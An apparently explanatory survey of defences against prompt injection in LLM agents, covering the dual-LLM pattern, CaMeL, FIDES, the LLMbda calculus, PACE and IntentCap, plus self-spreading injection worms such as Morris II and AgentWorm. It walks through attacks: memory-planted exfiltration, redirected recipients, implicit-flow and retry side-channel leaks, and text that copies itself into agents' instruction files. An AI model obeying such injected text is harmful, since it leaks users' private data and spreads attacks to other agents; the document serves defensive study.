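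Starting a new session to get the tools back is safe only if nothing untrusted carries over. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page made the model store an instruction in its long-term memory. Every later conversation loaded that memory, and the instruction made ChatGPT display images whose addresses contained the user's messages. The remedy is to treat the memory as untrusted too, so that loading it removes the same tools as opening a web page does.

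### Two models and a controller

An assistant can keep all three powers if no single model has them together. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing them between a privileged model, which takes the user's request and has the tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

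Willison's example is the request "Summarize my latest email". It runs as follows:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and call the result $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a call to the quarantined model with the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1".
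5. The controller replaces $VAR1 with the text of the email and runs the quarantined model.
6. The quarantined model writes a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged model asks the controller to display a short introduction followed by $VAR2.
8. The controller fills in the summary and shows the result to the user.

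Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete all the user's messages. The quarantined model may follow it and write a deletion request, but the controller just stores that output as text in $VAR2. The privileged model can refer to $VAR1 and $VAR2 by name but never reads their contents, so it takes the same actions it would have taken if the email were harmless. The user gets a useless summary, but no messages are deleted.

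### Which answers may pass back

Sometimes the privileged model needs to know what kind of email it is handling, such as an invoice or a complaint, before it can choose an action. Willison lets the quarantined model provide this information if it chooses from a fixed list of categories. The controller checks that the answer exactly matches one of the categories before passing it on. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can still make it choose the wrong category, but cannot insert their own text into the answer.

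Free text cannot be checked this way. A summary of a malicious email may repeat the planted instructions, exactly or in modified form, and if the controller passed that summary to the model with the tools, the model would read them. Willison therefore treats everything the quarantined model writes as untrusted, including text that has gone through several models.

*L3M* (2026) applies this idea to an agent that sorts bug reports. A separate model with no access to files or the network reads each report and answers "does this report a regression in the parser?" The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear". An attacker can therefore choose only one of three words, which conveys at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per question.

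*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) also lets numbers and true-or-false values through. In the paper's shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each product review and returns two integers, one of them a 0-to-10 score for how strongly the review supports the product. A dishonest review can get a 10, but an instruction hidden in it never reaches the privileged model, which presses the "buy" button. Without the scores, the privileged model would have to choose a product without any information from the reviews.

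Computers store text as numbers, so strictly speaking an integer can contain an instruction, although Jacob and colleagues argue that it cannot. The numbers 72 and 105 spell "Hi" in a standard code, and a longer list could spell any command. They limit the length of lists to prevent such attacks, so the protection comes from allowing only a few simple values.

The same doubt applies to short pieces of text. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing untrusted documentation to a strict description of the functions it covers, for example with names of at most 30 characters. In response, Willison gives the example run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance, a 29-character name that refers to a Unix command for deleting files.

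### What the division costs

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo all the protection.

It also leaves the user exposed to the quarantined model's text. In one of Willison's examples, a planted instruction makes the model encode the private data from its prompt as a string that looks meaningless. The model outputs the string with instructions to paste it into a box on another website to see a funny picture of a monkey. The controller can remove links and images from what it displays, but it cannot stop the user from copying text.

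Google used only part of the idea for the agent in its Chrome browser, isolating the model that checks actions rather than the one that plans them. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the planning model still reads web pages and so remains vulnerable to injections. A second model sees a description of each proposed action, but not the pages, and can veto the action. Text from a web page cannot reach this checker directly, but the checker may still misjudge whether an action serves the user. Parker presents the checker as one layer among several, along with user confirmations and limits on which sites the agent can use.

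*Trident* (2026) goes further than Willison by using three models. The planner receives only the names of stored values and answers in a fixed format, while a second model reads the untrusted data. A third model writes the rules for what the agent may do. It receives neither the data nor the planner's requests, so text planted in the data cannot influence the rules.

### Five related patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the dual-LLM pattern in a set of six. All of them aim to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once the agent has read it. The other five work as follows:

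- **Action-selector.** The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might be able to retrieve a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings, and nothing else.
- **Plan-then-execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted data, as in the example of the schedule for John Doe.
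- **Map-reduce.** A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. To collect this month's invoices, for instance, one copy per file decides whether that file contains an invoice, and another model emails the matching files to the accounts department.
- **Code-then-execute.** The model writes a complete program in place of a list of calls. The program can call tools and pass untrusted text to quarantined models.
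- **Context minimisation.** The software deletes text from the model's context once it has served its purpose. A car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's message into a database query and then deletes the message before writing a reply, so an instruction to offer a huge discount is no longer there to influence the reply.

The table shows what an attacker can still affect under each pattern. The last column gives the closest of Cohen's three limits, though the match is often loose.

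| Pattern | What untrusted text can still influence | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | In a tool's results, nothing that the model does; in a request, which listed action runs | Sharing |
| Plan-then-execute | The contents of planned calls, such as the body of an email | Function |
| Map-reduce | The answer about its own document | Sharing |
| Dual LLM | The contents of variables, and which category passes back | Transitivity |
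| Code-then-execute | The values in the program, and any choice the program makes by testing them | Function |
| Context minimisation | The query, and through it the reply | Transitivity |

Map-reduce is close to Cohen's isolationism, with one document in each partition. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to job applications. If one model reads all the CVs together, a candidate can hide an instruction in their own CV to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. If a separate copy of the model scores each CV, a candidate can still raise their own score but cannot change anyone else's.

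The dual-LLM pattern resembles Sandhu's sanitising program. The quarantined model may receive text from the email and send a checked category to the privileged model, which may not receive the email directly.

Plan-then-execute and code-then-execute limit function because received text can supply values for planned actions but cannot add new ones. This works only if the planned actions are narrow. If one of them is to run whatever commands a file contains, the file is again a program, which is the point Cohen made about interpreters.

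Context minimisation restricts transitivity only partly, since some of the deleted text may survive in what the model derived from it. In another of the case studies, a chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, looks up a diagnosis and explains it. Deleting the patient's message leaves the summary, which may still contain planted text. Deleting the summary as well keeps that text from influencing the explanation, but then the chatbot cannot tailor the explanation to anything the patient wrote.

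### A worked case: sorting files

In one of their ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that searches a computer for files and acts on them. A user might ask it to find all tax-related PDFs and move them into a folder called Taxes. The attacker controls the contents and name of at least one file, such as a document the user has downloaded.

The naive design gives the model a command line. The model can then do anything the user asks, but once it reads the malicious file, it may also run any command the attacker chooses. Asking the user to confirm each command helps little, because most people cannot tell what the commands do and the attacker can make a harmful one look routine.

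An action-selector would be immune because the model would never read a file. But someone would have to write all the commands in advance. The assistant also could no longer judge whether a vaguely named document relates to tax, which was the reason for using a language model.

Plan-then-execute brings back that judgement. The model might commit to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text can still make the assistant search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, because the plan fixes the commands but not which files they apply to or where those files go.

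The best design they consider combines map-reduce with the dual-LLM pattern. For the tax request, it might run like this:

```
for each PDF file f:
    answer = quarantined_model("Is this a tax document?", f)
    if answer is exactly "yes":
        move f to the folder Taxes
```

The privileged model writes these lines before any model opens a file. Each file goes to a fresh copy of the quarantined model, and the destination folder is written into the program. A malicious file can now only get itself moved into the Taxes folder, though this may still cause trouble if, for example, the user later forwards the whole folder to an accountant. The privileged model also must not read the list of file names, because the attacker may have written one of them.

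The design suits this request, which only requires asking a yes-or-no question about each file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are harder to divide, and that the privileged model may struggle to write a correct plan even for tasks that divide easily.

### Bob's address

The tax program has one more advantage, which is that the user named the destination. Often the destination is in the untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses an example from Google DeepMind in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are both in the meeting notes. Under the dual-LLM pattern, the plan might be:

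```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send(document, address)
```

An attacker who can write in the notes plants an instruction to give a different address for Bob. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the controller sends the document there. Every step runs in the intended order, and the privileged model never reads the notes. The attacker can also choose which document to receive by changing the answer to the other question.

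*SPA* (2026) points out that such an attack needs no explicit instruction, because a false address or bank account number presented as an ordinary fact is enough. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a web agent design that prevents injected instructions from changing the agent's plan, but it lists corrupted values among the attacks that remain possible.

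*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) is more reassuring about agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. If the plan is fixed, an attacker can steal data only when the user's task already includes both reading and sending something, and the attacker must corrupt both steps. The paper considers such tasks uncommon for these agents. However, reading and sending are most of an email assistant's job, and in Bob's case a single false answer is enough to misdirect the document.

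An attacker can corrupt the text of a message as well as its address. In Dongol's example, an agent asks a quarantined model to draft a reply to an outsider, using the outsider's email and the user's private notes. An instruction planted in the email makes the model quote the notes, and the agent sends the reply as planned.

Restricting the format of the answer doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker's address is as well formed as Bob's and a reply has to be free text. To keep the document from being sent to the attacker, the controller would need a record of where the address came from. The plain dual-LLM pattern doesn't keep one, but DeepMind's CaMeL and Costa and colleagues' FIDES do, by attaching labels to the data.

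## Labelling data and checking every action: capabilities and taint tracking

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which adds an interpreter and policies to the dual-LLM pattern. The interpreter, a program that runs other programs line by line, records where every value came from. The policies allow or block tool calls based on that record.

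### CaMeL's program and its tags

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. As Willison explains, the privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well. The program looks roughly like this:

```
1  email   = get_last_email()
2  address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", email)
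3  send_email(recipient = address,
              subject   = "Meeting tomorrow",
              body      = "Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds: *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. If the email came from Carol, an outsider, and only she and the user may read it, the tags might be:

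| Line | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email | Carol, through the mailbox | Carol and the user |
| 2 | address | Carol, through the mailbox and the quarantined model | Carol and the user |
| 3 | subject and body | the user's request | anyone |

Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, an ordinary Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In Willison's example, the policy always allows the assistant to read the last email, but allows it to send one only to a trusted recipient. Lines 1 and 2 therefore run. At line 3 the interpreter finds Carol among the sources of the address, so it stops before sending the email and can ask the user to approve it. It would also stop if Carol's email were honest, because the policy's decision does not depend on the email's wording.

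If the user's policies already mark the address as trusted, the message is sent without asking the user to confirm. The policy checks that the address is trusted, but not that it is Bob's, so Carol could plant the address of another trusted contact, who would receive the reminder instead. If the message is private, a rule about who may read it limits the harm, because it can block sending the data to anyone else.

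*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the other half of CaMeL's protection *control-flow integrity*. As in the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the program using only trusted information, so Carol's email can determine which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add a new one.

Somebody has to write and update the policies. Willison worries about leaving this to users, since he finds such rules hard to get right himself, even after two decades in application security. If the policies are too strict, the assistant will ask for approval so often that people start approving every request.

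CaMeL also detects a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, which may be after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the program before it starts, following every possible path and marking each variable by origin. For a program much like the one above, it can determine without opening any messages that the recipient will be untrusted. It then describes the path that leads to the forbidden call to the privileged model, which can write a better plan.

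This check is feasible because the restricted Python excludes open-ended loops, and CaMeLoT treats any remaining loop as if it could stop after any number of iterations. Treating loops this way makes CaMeLoT reject some safe programs. CaMeLoT also leaves checks that depend on actual values, such as whether an address is on the user's list, to the interpreter at run time.

### Tags and the older kind of capability

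*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that in older security writing, a capability is an unforgeable token that both names an object and grants rights to it. An assistant built on such tokens could write to Bob only if somebody had given it a token for doing so. A CaMeL tag describes a value but grants no rights, and a policy checks the tag when the value reaches a tool.

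A program that loses a token can no longer perform the action that the token permits, but a system that loses a tag may allow an action it should have refused. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of Microsoft's FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a similar problem in CaMeL's interpreter, where inserting an untrusted value into a fixed piece of text makes the value trusted.

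Labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these systems label everything the user enters as trusted, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system treats it as the user's own words.

### FIDES and the label of a conversation

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop and does not require a complete program in advance. A component called the planner receives each new message and chooses whether to query the model, call a tool, or finish. The planning loop checks any tool call against a policy before carrying it out.

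Every message, argument and tool result has a label with an integrity part and a confidentiality part. For confidentiality, FIDES can use sets of permitted readers, which are more precise than "secret" and "public". The join of two such sets is their intersection, so if A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the planning loop gives the answer the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. Costa and colleagues mention a less cautious method, which identifies the messages that influenced the answer and runs the model again on only those. Under the cautious rule, a simple labelled agent behaves like a subject under Biba's low-water-mark policy. After it reads one email from a stranger, its whole conversation is untrusted, and so is every tool call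 it later requests.

FIDES prevents this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation. If adding a part would make the conversation less trusted or reduce who is allowed to read it, the planner stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the rest of the result, so it gets more useful information than if every result were hidden, without making the conversation's label worse.

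Suppose Ann asks for a summary of her two latest emails, to be sent to her manager, Maya. One email is from Leo, a colleague, and the other is from a stranger. Writing T for trusted and U for untrusted, the labels could be:

| Step | Item | Label | Where FIDES puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's request | the request | (T, everyone) | conversation |
| Read the emails | the tool's message "2 emails found" | (T, everyone) | conversation |
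| | Leo's email | (T, {Ann, Leo, Maya}) | variable m1 |
| | the stranger's email | (U, {Ann, Maya}) | variable m2 |
| Quarantined model summarises m1 and m2 | the summary | (U, {Ann, Maya}) | variable s |
| Send s to Maya | the request to send, and the recipient | (T, everyone) | conversation |

The label of the summary is the join of the labels of the two emails:

(T ⊔ U, {Ann, Leo, Maya} ∩ {Ann, Maya}) = (U, {Ann, Maya}).

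Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential tool call only if the call and its arguments are trusted, though a designer can relax this for some arguments, such as the body of a message. The confidentiality rule allows information to go only to people who are allowed to read it. Maya's address is trusted because it comes from Ann's request, and Maya is allowed to read the summary. If the integrity rule is relaxed for message bodies, FIDES sends the summary.

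FIDES would refuse to send the same summary to Leo, although he wrote one of the emails, because he isn't allowed to read the other. It would also refuse to send the summary to an address from the stranger's email, because that address is labelled U. If the planner had put the stranger's email directly into the conversation, FIDES would have refused to send the summary even to Maya. The stranger can still make the summary misleading.

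Sometimes the planner needs a variable's contents. It can request them, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. Alternatively, it can send a question to a quarantined model whose output must follow a fixed schema, such as yes or no. The software enforces the schema as the model generates its answer and stores the answer in a new variable.

FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, so a policy can treat an untrusted yes-or-no answer differently from untrusted free text. The policy might let a yes-or-no answer affect a consequential action, which is a form of endorsement, because the answer carries at most one bit. But one bit can matter a great deal if the question is whether to pay an invoice. Garby and colleagues add that a reviewer cannot tell from a given run whether such an exception was harmless or a leak. The exception was switched off in FIDES's own evaluation.

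With suitable policies, FIDES stopped the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with planted instructions. Without policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself.

### Cohen's flow lists in a new form

FIDES can also record integrity as a set of possible writers. The join is then a union, so if A, B and C could have written one text and B, C and D another, any of the four could have influenced a combination of the two. This set is very close to Cohen's flow list and has the same weakness of not recording the order in which people changed the text. Cohen's flow lists have no counterpart to reader sets because they were meant to stop infection, not to keep secrets.

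Cohen feared that cautious labels would become more and more restrictive until nothing could be shared. An agent's conversation is especially prone to this because it lasts for the whole task and every message adds to it. FIDES keeps data with restrictive labels in variables outside the conversation, so an email with such a label restricts only the values computed from it. This works as long as the planner can choose its next action without reading the email.

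### When the choice of action carries the information

Labels on values track explicit flows, in which a program copies a value or computes another value from it. Information can also pass through the choice of which action to take, as in this program:

```
if balance > 100000:
    send_email("x@example.com", "Hello")
```

Neither the address nor the greeting depends on the balance, but the recipient learns something about the balance from whether the message arrives, which is an implicit flow. Attackers can also use implicit flows to influence what a program does. If a program files a complaint whenever the quarantined model answers "yes" about a stranger's email, the stranger can decide whether the program files it. Control-flow integrity permits this because the branch was already in the program.

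FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which means that for any given path through the agent's possible actions, the public data at the end depends only on the public data at the start. Secrets therefore cannot reach public places along that path, but an observer may still learn something from which path the agent took. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this too would essentially mean forbidding any call that may write public data after a call that may read a secret. An assistant that had read a private mailbox could then no longer post anything publicly.

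CaMeL has a normal mode, in which tags follow only data, and a strict mode, in which tags also follow the conditions that control a value. In strict mode, "Hello" in the example would inherit the restrictions on the balance, and a policy could block it from being sent.

Dongol also settles whether 25 small example agents are relatively secure, meaning that an injection leaks nothing the plan would not leak anyway. The verdicts most relevant to CaMeL are:

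| Design | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Two models, no tags | Leaks, because the quarantined model can quote private notes in a reply that the plan sends |
| Two models, normal-mode tags | Secure whatever the quarantined model does, but refuses the honest reply too |
| The same, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks through the choice of branch |
| The user approves the next use of a tool | Leaks, because an injected message can use up the approval |
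| The user approves the exact message | Secure if the attacker sees only the messages and their order; leaks if the attacker can also time them |

The second design is secure because no reply reaches the attacker, but it fails if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, for instance in an error log.

In the third design, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both are public constants, so each message passes the tag check. But planted text can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the attacker learns one bit about them. This agent satisfies explicit secrecy, the standard FIDES uses, but not Dongol's standard. Strict mode is meant to close this channel, but Dongol leaves the proof to future work. The leak is plausible in practice, since an honest planner could easily write a plan that answers yes or no to an email.

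The last two verdicts are relevant when CaMeL asks the user whether to allow a call that a policy has refused. The question should specify the exact message and recipient, because permission to "send an email" could be used for an email the user didn't mean to approve. Dongol's proofs cover only leaks, so they don't rule out an injection that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything.

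Tracking conditions isn't always enough either. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL based on an example that J. S. Fenton published in 1974. It works roughly like this:

```
1  tmp  = True
2  rich = True
3  if balance > 100000: tmp = False
4  if tmp:  rich = False
5  if rich: send_email("x@example.com", "Hello")
```

If the balance is high, line 3 sets tmp to false and the interpreter marks it secret. Line 4 then does not change rich. The interpreter marks a variable only when an assignment to it runs, so rich is still public and line 5 sends the message. If the balance is low, tmp stays true, line 4 sets rich to false and no message is sent. The recipient can therefore tell whether the balance is high, even though every check has passed. A planner that has read nothing malicious is unlikely to write such a program, so this is mainly a danger if the planner is compromised or happens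 to write one by mistake.

A second leak lies outside the interpreter, in the ordinary loop CaMeL can use to try again when a program fails. This loop doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked the previous attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and twenty suitable attempts would reveal a whole number below about a million. CaMeL censors error messages between attempts, but this gives no formal guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues note that DeepMind's own paper demonstrates two side channels and discusses a third, based on timing.

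### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to remove such gaps. Every value has a label. The conversation with the model also has one, which is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. A program can *clear* a conversation or *fork* it, which means working in a temporary copy and then discarding it. A programmer can build a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, adding a stranger's email to it and keeping only the labelled answer. If a model replies with code, the interpreter runs the code under the label of the conversation that produced it. Code that the model writes after reading the stranger's email therefore cannot produce trusted results unless someone endorses them.

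The language handles Fenton's problem by stopping a program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch controlled by a secret. Stopping the program can itself reveal something about the secret, and the main theorem allows for this.

The theorem compares two runs whose starting points differ only in things a given observer may not see. Models answer at random, so it compares the probabilities of the outcomes visible to that observer. Let Δ be half the sum of the differences between these probabilities, and let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that each run fails to finish. Then

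Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If both runs always finish, Δ is 0 and the observer learns nothing. If one run fails to finish 10 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, Δ is at most 0.15. The result holds for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and it covers the same interpreter that calls the model. Developers still have to label the data sources correctly and put checks on the tools that matter.

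The language also has a command for endorsing data. For example, an agent might sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, endorse the category and use it as the subject of a reply. A second theorem shows that endorsing data in this way can never expose a secret, though it can still let bad data through.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language. It first practises its plan in a simulated world, where it can safely correct mistakes, and then runs the plan on the real accounts. The practice run replaces CaMeL's untracked retries. They tested Randori with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Without the endorsement command, the agent blocked this attack but could no longer pay a legitimate bill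 from a file.

This is a weaker test of the labels than it appears. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed tool calls or file reads that the plan would never contain, so it would have failed without any labels. With its policies switched off, CaMeL let through only 5 attacks in 622 completed runs. In two of those five, the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, and the privileged model wrote a plan that worked as an interpreter, with a branch for each tool and the file's contents determining which branches ran.

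### Attackers who know the policy

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance. Detectors also looked good against fixed attacks before attackers adapted. Narisetty and colleagues argue that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES need the same adaptive testing, and in June 2026 they reported a small trial of a related system, Progent. Progent doesn't label data but uses rules that allow or deny tool calls based on the tool's name and arguments. A language model writes these rules and updates them as results arrive. The adaptive attack presented a harmful action to this model as a routine part of the task. The table gives the average attack success rate over three runs.

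| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the request sound harmless to the rule-writing model also made it less forceful to the agent. They tested a single attack template on eight tasks from each group, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which ignored the planted text in the workspace tasks even without a defence. Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. The trial shows that one modest attempt to fool the rule-writer failed, but it provides little evidence about CaMeL or FIDES, whose checks use no such model. Teams of attacking agents, like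 those Kurakin and colleagues used against undefended models, would be a much harder test.

### Permissions drawn from the request

A rule such as "send only to trusted recipients" applies to every task, regardless of the user's request. Two systems from autumn 2026 try to work out narrower permissions for each request. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes its decision just before each tool call. It turns the user's request into capabilities that resemble the older kind, because each grants a right to act on a particular resource, within a budget and until an expiry time. A model's output cannot create or widen these capabilities.

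PACE makes two checks. The first lists the concrete effects of the proposed call, such as writing to a certain file, and looks for a capability that covers each of them. The second treats the recorded data flows as a network. It searches for the lowest-weight set of links in the proposed call whose removal would separate secrets and untrusted data from an unsafe effect. In principle, PACE could remove one argument and let the rest of the call go ahead. In one set of tests, it found links to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, but it never changed a call in this way.

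In a comparison of PACE's parts, the flow check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but reduced completed tasks from 76.8 to 13.6 per cent. This is much like the drift towards isolation that Cohen predicted. The version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested therefore allows a call that the flow check blocked if the first check finds that the request authorises its effects. Their proof that sources stay separated from unsafe effects applies to a stricter version, which they did not test. The proof also covers only flows that PACE records, so it may not cover a secret that a model has paraphrased.

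Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search on 30 attacks whose goals lay outside what the user had authorised. The search succeeded against the undefended agent in 21 cases and against PACE in none, though with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11 per cent. The search did not cover attempts to corrupt actions the user had authorised, which are harder for permissions of this kind to stop.

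The PACE paper's comparisons with other designs are hard to interpret. In its runs of CaMeL on AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks worked 36 per cent of the time with one model, compared with 8 per cent for PACE. On a set of web tasks, FIDES did worse than no defence with all three models. Checking tool calls should not make an agent easier to attack, so how the systems were set up probably accounts for part of the difference.

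Zheng and colleagues' IntentCap instead divides a permission into fields and restricts which sources may fill each one. The user's request supplies the goal and the destinations, workflow instructions supply the procedure, and the tool's description supplies its interface. Documents and tool results may supply only observed values. In the example of the two PDFs and the software repository, a language model proposes a *lease*, here a single-use permission to create an issue report. The lease must point to the words in the user's request that name the repository. Ordinary code checks this before the call and refuses a repository that appears only in a PDF. Even an attacker who controls the model cannot make it grant more than the user authorised.

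Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged the four sources into a single trusted one, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, so most of the protection comes from keeping the sources separate. The tests used only recorded events, and Zheng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on the labels and leases to future work. The prototype also handles pasted text more carefully than systems that trust everything the user types, because it doesn't let text of doubtful origin fill any field that grants authority.

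Such a rule would also stop the reminder to Bob. The user named Bob but not his address, and the only address available is in Carol's email. The assistant has to ask the user unless it has been authorised to take the address from there.

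## When injected text spreads from agent to agent

Carol's email could redirect one message. An attacker can also write text that makes a model copy that text into its output. If another agent reads the output and does the same, the text spreads without further work by the attacker. This kind of prompt injection is the closest to Fred Cohen's virus.

Networks of agents have all three properties that let viruses spread on 1980s computers. Agents share information through mailboxes, common folders and direct messages. The sharing is transitive because an agent bases its output on what it has read. Interpretation is general because a model may follow any text in its prompt, whoever wrote it. Planted text can also lie dormant in two kinds of storage. One is a retrieval store, a collection of past documents from which software picks those most similar to the current task and adds them to the prompt.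 The other is long-term memory, the notes an assistant keeps between sessions.

Cohen's definition requires a virus to alter another program. A planted email that waits in a retrieval store alters no program, so it is more like a worm. Text that gets an agent to rewrite its own standing instructions fits the definition better, because those instructions function much like a program. Researchers use both "virus" and "worm" loosely. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes malware that uses a language model to plan its break-ins. In the cases below, the injected text instead spreads through the model itself.

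### Five agents and one restricted link

Suppose a company runs five agents. Mail reads customers' emails and passes information to Notes and Calendar. Notes passes information to Calendar and Code, and Code passes its work to Release, which publishes software. Injected text in a customer's email infects Mail. The table shows which agents the text can reach after each hand-over.

| Hand-overs from Mail | All links open | Notes → Code restricted |
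|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes, Calendar | Notes, Calendar |
| 2 | Code | none |
| 3 | Release | none |

The link from Notes to Code can be restricted without being cut. Notes might send only an issue number and a category from a fixed list, which leaves no room for a copy of the injected text. The message can still show that a customer reported a crash, without including the customer's words. Restricting the link from Mail to Calendar would not protect any agent, because the text could still reach Calendar through Notes.

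The table shows the furthest the text could spread. If each hand-over succeeds 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, one attempt reaches Release with probability 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts reaches it is about 98 per cent. With the restricted link, the text never reaches Release by this route, however many attempts the attacker makes.

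### The experiments of 2024

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested self-copying text on email assistants and called the attack Morris II, after the 1988 internet worm. (Stav Cohen is not the Fred Cohen of the virus paper.) They built mailboxes for 20 employees of the energy company Enron, using 100 real emails for each, and added a poisoned email to every mailbox. To draft a message, each assistant retrieved similar emails and put them in a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With 20 emails in the prompt, about one in five replies contained both private information from the mailbox and an exact copy of the poisoned text. The recipient's assistant would then store that reply.

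The success rate depended heavily on whether the software retrieved the poisoned email. When it could retrieve 70 per cent of a mailbox, it picked up the email 77 per cent of the time if the text opened with a description of Enron, but only 20 per cent of the time if it opened with greetings. In a separate test that assumed the email was retrieved, the text and its harmful effect survived more than 90 per cent of the time up to the 11th hand-over. By the 20th, they survived between 40 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on how many emails were in the prompt.

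In this experiment, the stolen information goes to whomever the victim writes to next, and the attacker never receives it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the attack also needs an application that stores and retrieves incoming mail automatically. A later version of the work, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days.

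In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents working in sequence. The first agent read a document containing injected text, and later agents summarised or edited the result. Injected text that copied itself succeeded about 20 per cent less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages than when every agent saw all of them. When agents had only this partial view, text that did not copy itself often failed to get past the second agent.

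They also simulated towns in which GPT-4o agents chatted in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the infection reached all ten agents in a small town after about five rounds, and all 50 in the largest town after about 11. It spread through the agents' memory. Each agent rated its memories for importance and recalled the top three, and the planted text included a line that inflated its own rating. Without that line, the infection died out within a few rounds.

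### Configuration files, ideas and shared documents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw loads a set of instruction files every time it starts. In the attack, one agent gets another to add the planted text to those files, so this attack comes closest to Cohen's definition of a virus. A trial counted as a success only if the text stayed in the files, its harmful command ran after a restart, and the text spread to another agent. Across five models, 63 per cent of 2,250 trials succeeded, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5.

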